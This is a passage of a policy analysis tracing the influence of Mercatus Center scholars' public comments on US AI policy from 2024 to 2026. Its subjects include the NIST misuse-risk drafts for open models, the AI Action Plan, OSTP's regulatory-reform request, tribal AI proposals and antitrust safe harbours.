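The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a second draft, and several of its changes suited developers of open-weight models.

| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening description | "Guidelines" | "Voluntary guidelines" |
| Third objective | Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorised access "(if necessary)" |
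| Decision to release | Increase access, including by publishing weights, only when misuse risk is adequately managed | Base the decision on the available safeguards and how well they work |
| Comparison with tools that attackers already have | A recommendation within the impact assessment | Part of the document's scope, as "marginal risk" |
| Organisations other than the developer | One paragraph | A section covering eight groups, including sites that host models |

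The new third objective comes closest to answering Ball. The institute defined unauthorised access as access by people the developer has not authorised, so a developer who deliberately publishes its weights no longer appears to be failing. The wider use of marginal risk also helps open developers, because it excludes dangers that would exist anyway. But it is stricter than Ball's "but for" standard, because a model that makes an attack somewhat easier adds marginal risk even if the attack would have happened without it.

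The section on other organisations addresses a problem that the first draft had mostly left to the developer. Someone who has published a model can't monitor every copy, but a site that hosts it can set terms of use and report signs of abuse. Although the revision relaxed some of the guidance, the institute still told developers who rely on secrecy to adjust or halt their work if the risk of unauthorised access grew too high.

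A change between drafts is better evidence of influence than the mere agreement seen in 2016, and the revised third objective matches one of Ball's specific complaints. But TechFreedom, a technology law think tank, also objected to the treatment of open models. The AI Alliance, a coalition founded by IBM and Meta to promote open AI, sent a detailed response and later said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner 2024), a post updated in March 2026, mentions feedback from more than 70 experts.

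Pressure also came from within the Commerce Department. Days after the first draft appeared, NTIA published a separate report that described many benefits of open models and recommended against restricting them for now. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024) welcomed it on 30 July, nearly six weeks before Ball filed. His comment may have contributed to the revision, but the institute that wrote the draft had plenty of other reasons to make the same changes.

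NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order behind the project, and in June the government renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Werner described the guidelines as still active in August 2025, but no final version seems to have appeared since.

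## Comments to the White House since 2025

In January 2025 President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan, and on 6 February the White House science office, OSTP, asked the public what the plan should contain. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists 10,068 responses, compared with 161 to OSTP's 2016 request. There is no known response from a Mercatus scholar, though it would be easy to miss one among so many. The centre's clearest link is Dean Ball, who left Mercatus for OSTP while officials were still writing the plan.

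### Dean Ball and the AI Action Plan

MeriTalk's *OSTP Taps Dean Ball as Senior AI Emerging Tech Advisor* quotes Ball's LinkedIn post calling the job "a thrill and honor". According to FedScoop, he came from Mercatus, where he had been a research fellow for the past year. CDO Magazine's *White House Appoints Dean Ball as AI Policy Advisor* (2025) reported the appointment on 30 April, about six weeks after the deadline for comments on the plan. The Berkman Klein Center's *Dean Woodley Ball* page also lists him as an adviser to the National Science Foundation, which had helped to run the request for comments.

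The White House issued the plan on 23 July. Ball was a former adviser by 15 August, when he discussed it on the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). He had been in government for only a few months, including the end of the drafting. Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?*, a news report on his move to OpenAI in July 2026, calls him the plan's "architect". The journalist's label suggests a large role but does not identify which passages he wrote.

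The plan's passage on open models let developers decide whether to release their models' weights and promised government support for open development. Its recommendations aimed to get computing power to startups and academics and to help smaller businesses adopt open models. In 2024, Ball had asked NIST for guidance on misuse that developers of open models could follow. He and the White House agreed that open models are valuable, but the passage did not address his request for better advice on safeguards.

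Many others had also asked for support for open models. Just Security, a law and policy website, summarised some of the responses to the February request. The Center for Democracy and Technology wanted the plan to keep the United States "a home for open model development", and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wanted the government to back the release of open models and datasets. Several respondents worried about competition from China, and OpenAI cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that the gap was closing.

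Ball's appointment is also weaker evidence of his comment's influence than a citation in the plan would have been, because he would have brought the same opinions to OSTP without having written to NIST.

### OSTP's question about rules that hinder AI

The plan also directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations were hindering AI. OSTP published its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 26 September and gave respondents a month to reply.

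OSTP's diagnosis was that most federal rules predate modern AI and assume that a human makes each decision, can explain it and is responsible for it. Medical device rules, for instance, expect a product to change in occasional, separate updates, whereas an AI diagnostic tool may change continuously. OSTP sorted the resulting barriers into five kinds:

- rules that don't fit AI but could still meet their aims if officials applied them flexibly
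- laws so tied to human actors that only new legislation or a thorough rewrite would help
- rules that plausibly cover AI but leave people unsure how to comply
- rules aimed directly at AI, such as guidance that stops federal workers from using it on their office computers
- organisational problems, such as staff who don't know that they can grant a waiver

OSTP asked respondents to cite the exact provision wherever they could, which would make their answers easier to trace. This made the request more like the budget office's 2001 call for rules to reform than OSTP's open-ended questions of 2016. OSTP also wrote that "complete de-regulation" could not deliver the benefits of AI, because people need to trust the technology before they will use it.

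The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group in Washington, called on OSTP to withdraw the request. *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* rejected the premise that existing laws are a hindrance and objected that OSTP had asked only which rules get in the way of AI, not which protections are missing. It listed harms from systems already in use, including biased decisions about housing and jobs and chatbots that endanger children. EPIC argued that a law written without AI in mind is a reason for more protection, and that loosening rules later penalises companies that have spent money complying with them.

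EPIC was right to criticize the questions, because none of the six questions invited respondents to propose a new safeguard for its own sake, and the answers were bound to give a lopsided picture of what AI policy needs. But OSTP did ask how to change unsuitable rules "while preserving regulatory objectives", and what standards or guidance would make unclear rules clearer. Someone who wanted stricter standards could have asked for them in response to the question about unclear rules. If OSTP had withdrawn the request, it would also have learned less about rules that really are out of date.

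### Stratmann's proposals for tribal governments

Stratmann responded on the closing day, 27 October, proposing eight reforms to help Native American tribal governments use AI in places such as clinics, schools and courts. He argued that federal programmes often route money and approvals through the states, which doesn't suit tribes, and that agencies and suppliers hesitate when they aren't sure which rules apply. He thought agencies could carry out all eight reforms without new legislation. For each, he named who should act, what legal or administrative means they should use and how to measure success.

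| Reform | Who acts | Lever | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat tribes like states by default | OSTP and the budget office (OMB) | Policy memorandum and guidance | Programmes with parity wording; approval times for tribes and states |
| Accept tribal digital identity systems that meet NIST standards | Homeland Security with NIST; Interior | Guidance and technical help | Approved tribal providers; federal bodies that accept them |
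| Recognise tribal AI policies as the main compliance framework | OMB, OSTP and agencies that serve tribes | Guidance and a checklist | Approval time for policies; programmes that recognise them |
| Fast track for small AI pilots | OMB | Generic clearance and template notices | Median approval time; pilots launched |
| Security by control, not location | General Services Administration with NIST | Cloud security baseline and checklist | Days to authorisation; share of customers holding their own keys |
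| Let tribes buy AI services directly with grant money | OMB | Procurement guidance | Purchases approved; time taken |
| Three tiers of data | OSTP, NTIA, Interior and Justice | Model licences | Licences issued; turnaround; audit results |
| Standard agreements for sharing data | NTIA, Health and Human Services, Interior and Justice | Model agreements | Agreements signed; time to signature; audit pass rates |

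The fast track would shorten reviews under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which normally requires a federal agency to get OMB's approval before it puts the same questions to ten or more people. These reviews can take months. If an agency sponsored a tribal housing office's trial of an AI tool and wanted to collect information from applicants, OMB would use a generic clearance, which approves a class of similar collections in advance, so each new trial would need only a short check. OMB would also publish consent forms and plain-language notices that tribes could adopt without legal drafting. Stratmann would then look at the median approval time for tribal pilots and how many had started.

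Both measures track speed and volume, so OMB could improve them by approving poor pilots. Neither would show whether a pilot had helped anyone. Stratmann reduced the danger by making the fast track temporary and limiting it to pilots that use de-identified data. But the data limit could exclude some of the most useful tools, since software that books clinic appointments needs patients' identities.

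He proposes treating tribes like states by default wherever AI policy gives states discretion or a quicker route, "unless a statute clearly provides otherwise". Many laws mention only states, and agencies could easily disagree about whether leaving out tribes counts as clearly providing otherwise. OMB can guide how officials use their discretion, but it can't give tribes a power that Congress reserved for states.

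On security, Stratmann wanted tribes to hold the encryption keys to their data and to be able to check logs of who had opened it. They could then choose between their own servers, a separate protected environment and a large commercial cloud. A rule about where data must be stored would restrict that choice, and would do little to protect the data if the company running the server could read it all. Even when a tribe holds the keys, an AI service usually has to decrypt data to work on it, and a court order may still reach records held by a cloud company. Stratmann partly recognised this legal risk in an appendix for Congress, where he proposed that state court orders, including those for cloud records, should need a tribal court's recognition before anyone enforces them in Indian Country.

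His data tiers separate personal information, which privacy law already covers, from cultural knowledge that a tribe has kept private and from information already public. Outsiders would need a licence to use the private cultural knowledge, and the tribe would set the conditions and the price. Public information would stay open to researchers and journalists. A licence binds only those who sign it, so it would do little against a developer who got a copy from somebody else.

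Stratmann's proposals included oversight. Under his proposal, federal programmes would accept a tribe's AI policy only if it was consistent with federal privacy and security rules and with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing risks. He also relied on access logs and compliance audits. He wanted the security authorisation that cloud services need before federal agencies can use them to be made quicker rather than abolished, with agencies accepting one another's reviews. That authorisation covers only sales to government customers, so it is much narrower than a requirement to get permission before releasing a product at all. He was more lenient about who does the checking, and would let a tribe's own attestation replace sign-off by a state.

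He proposed testing the ideas in a trial with 14 tribes that were keen to start early. They would try the parity rule, the fast track, the cloud reforms and the data tiers together, and publish quarterly figures on costs, delays and services, such as waiting times for clinic appointments. The trial could show whether the package is workable, but it would be much less useful for finding out which reform made the difference, since all four would start at once. Volunteers may also do better than other tribes would.

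OSTP had announced that it would not respond to individual submissions, so any effect of Stratmann's comment would have to show up in later agency actions. His specific proposals make such an effect easier to trace. OMB guidance with parity wording for tribes, or a generic clearance for tribal AI pilots, would be unusual enough to make his comment a plausible source.

### A second answer, on tax and training

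Another Mercatus scholar replied to OSTP on the same day. Sharfuddin (2025), in *Response to Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the tax code favours machines over people. A company can deduct the cost of an AI server in the year of purchase, but the rules limit or disallow deductions for much of the training staff need to use it.

One restriction excludes education that prepares someone for a "new trade or business". Sharfuddin thought this penalises workers whose existing jobs are changing because of AI. Another caps tax-free educational assistance at $5,250 a year, a figure set in 1986 that inflation has eroded. She wanted to relax these and other restrictions and let companies deduct all genuine job-related training immediately, as they can with equipment.

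She called the reforms "low-cost" and "high-return" but didn't estimate the lost revenue or how much extra training companies would provide. Some of the lost revenue would subsidize training that employers had already planned. OSTP can't change the tax code, so Congress would have to pass the larger reforms.

The administration had already moved in this direction. *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026), written by a Mercatus colleague of Sharfuddin's for Truth on the Market, notes that the AI Action Plan urged the Treasury to clarify that employers can reimburse AI training tax-free. The plan came out three months before Sharfuddin's comment, so the comment can't have prompted that step. Her request for full and immediate deductions went further, and its appearance in later tax proposals would be better evidence of her influence.

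### Comments to other agencies in 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on when competitors may work together, then asked whether to issue new guidance. Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, responded in April 2026 with *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*. He asked for antitrust safe harbours, meaning kinds of cooperation that the agencies would ordinarily not challenge. These would cover joint AI research, building data centres and their power supply, technical standards and safety testing, and sharing information about privacy tools.

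Abbott worried that companies would forgo useful projects because they feared prosecution, much as Thierer and Castillo had worried in 2016 that regulation would prevent such projects. He thought antitrust law could also discourage safety work, such as agreements between developers on how to test models, report incidents or prevent misuse. The safe harbours would not cover price-fixing, dividing up customers or agreements on wages.

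The difficult cases are standards that improve safety and also shut out competitors. Abbott would withhold protection if safety was a pretext, but officials may not be able to tell at the start whether it is. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam 2026) describes how such a standard could arise for AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf. Several companies each want their own method of identifying agents to become the one others build on, and the company that succeeds would gain a lasting advantage.

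About six weeks before Abbott's comment, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on NIST's Request for Information* had already urged NIST to encourage the same two agencies to consider a safe harbour for AI safety and security work. If the agencies adopt one, Abbott's comment will be only one of its possible sources.

The institute was responding to NIST's request for views on the security of AI agents, which closed on 9 March 2026 and was meant to inform voluntary guidelines. Wallsten and Oh Lam's selection from more than 80 substantive filings includes none from Mercatus. They also caution that such guidelines may not be voluntary in practice, because courts may treat a published NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers may insist on it. Stratmann's proposal would similarly require tribes to follow a voluntary NIST framework to have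 their own policies recognised.

No Mercatus comment has surfaced on the FTC's July 2026 proposed policy statement on AI accuracy either, but Adam Thierer responded for his new employer, R Street. The FTC was considering whether companies deceive customers when they build undisclosed ideological aims into their AI systems. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, replied that enforcing such a policy would make the government a judge of political speech, which the First Amendment forbids. But they did want federal action against the growing number of state AI laws.

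### Advance approval in 2026

The Trump administration set out a light-touch national framework in early 2026, but by late May some officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", according to *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article critical of the change. That would be close to the advance approval system Thierer and Castillo opposed ten years earlier. No such general federal requirement seems to have been in force by late 2026.
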